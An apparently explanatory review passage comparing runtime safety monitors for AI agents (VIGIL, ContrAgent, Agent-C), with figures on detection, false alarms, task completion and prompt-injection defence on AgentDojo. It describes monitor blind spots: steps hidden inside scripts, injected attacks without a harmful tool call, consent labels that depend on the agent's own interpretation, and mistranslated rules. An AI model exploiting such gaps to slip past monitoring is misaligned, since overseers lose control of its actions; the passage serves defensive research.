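VIGIL's accuracy depended heavily on reading command arguments. Without this, the share of violations it found fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 16.2%. Some of the remaining misses occurred when a script carried out several steps internally, so they never appeared as separate events. VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per trace on average, including 4.05 seconds for the language model that translates the rules. A deployment could store these translations for reuse.

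Labelling errors can almost disappear when tools have typed arguments. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs from SOPBench and corrected the most influential label, which records whether the main action succeeded. Correcting this label raised ContrAgent's detection rate only from 75.1% to 75.4%. ContrAgent missed the remaining quarter of the runs because its contracts did not cover them.

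Classifiers that read free text can prevent an agent from completing many more ordinary tasks than label-based monitors do. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which text inside a tool's output tries to redirect the agent. With GPT-4o, a classifier for such text reduced successful attacks from 47.7% to 7.95%, but the agent completed only 41.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 72.6%. In a replay of recorded runs, ContrAgent reduced successful attacks to 11.1% and left 71.8% of ordinary tasks completed. It blocked actions whose target came from a tool's output and was neither in the user's request nor on a list of legitimate targets. That list came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed monitor would not have. Across 22 models, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call, so it had no event to block.

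The source of an approval also matters. In the tests of Agent-C, a special tool call recorded the user's consent. If the agent makes that call, the label *approve* records the agent's interpretation of the conversation. Hong and colleagues instead use ordinary code to ask the user for confirmation, so the label does not depend on the agent.

Translating a written rule into a formula can also introduce errors. VIGIL raised one false alarm because the language model left the word "bulk" out of a rule about bulk calendar changes, so the monitor flagged a single rescheduled meeting. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark for a different translation task, turning plain descriptions into formal planning problems. GPT-4o's output was well formed in 96.1% of cases but correct in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

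Newer models may translate rules more accurately, though results also depend on the task. In one test of Agent-C, rules translated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same compliance and task success as handwritten ones. ContrAgent translates each formula back into plain language for a person to review. This review is useful because a monitor that perfectly enforces a mistranslated rule would still show 100% compliance when compliance is computed from the same formula.
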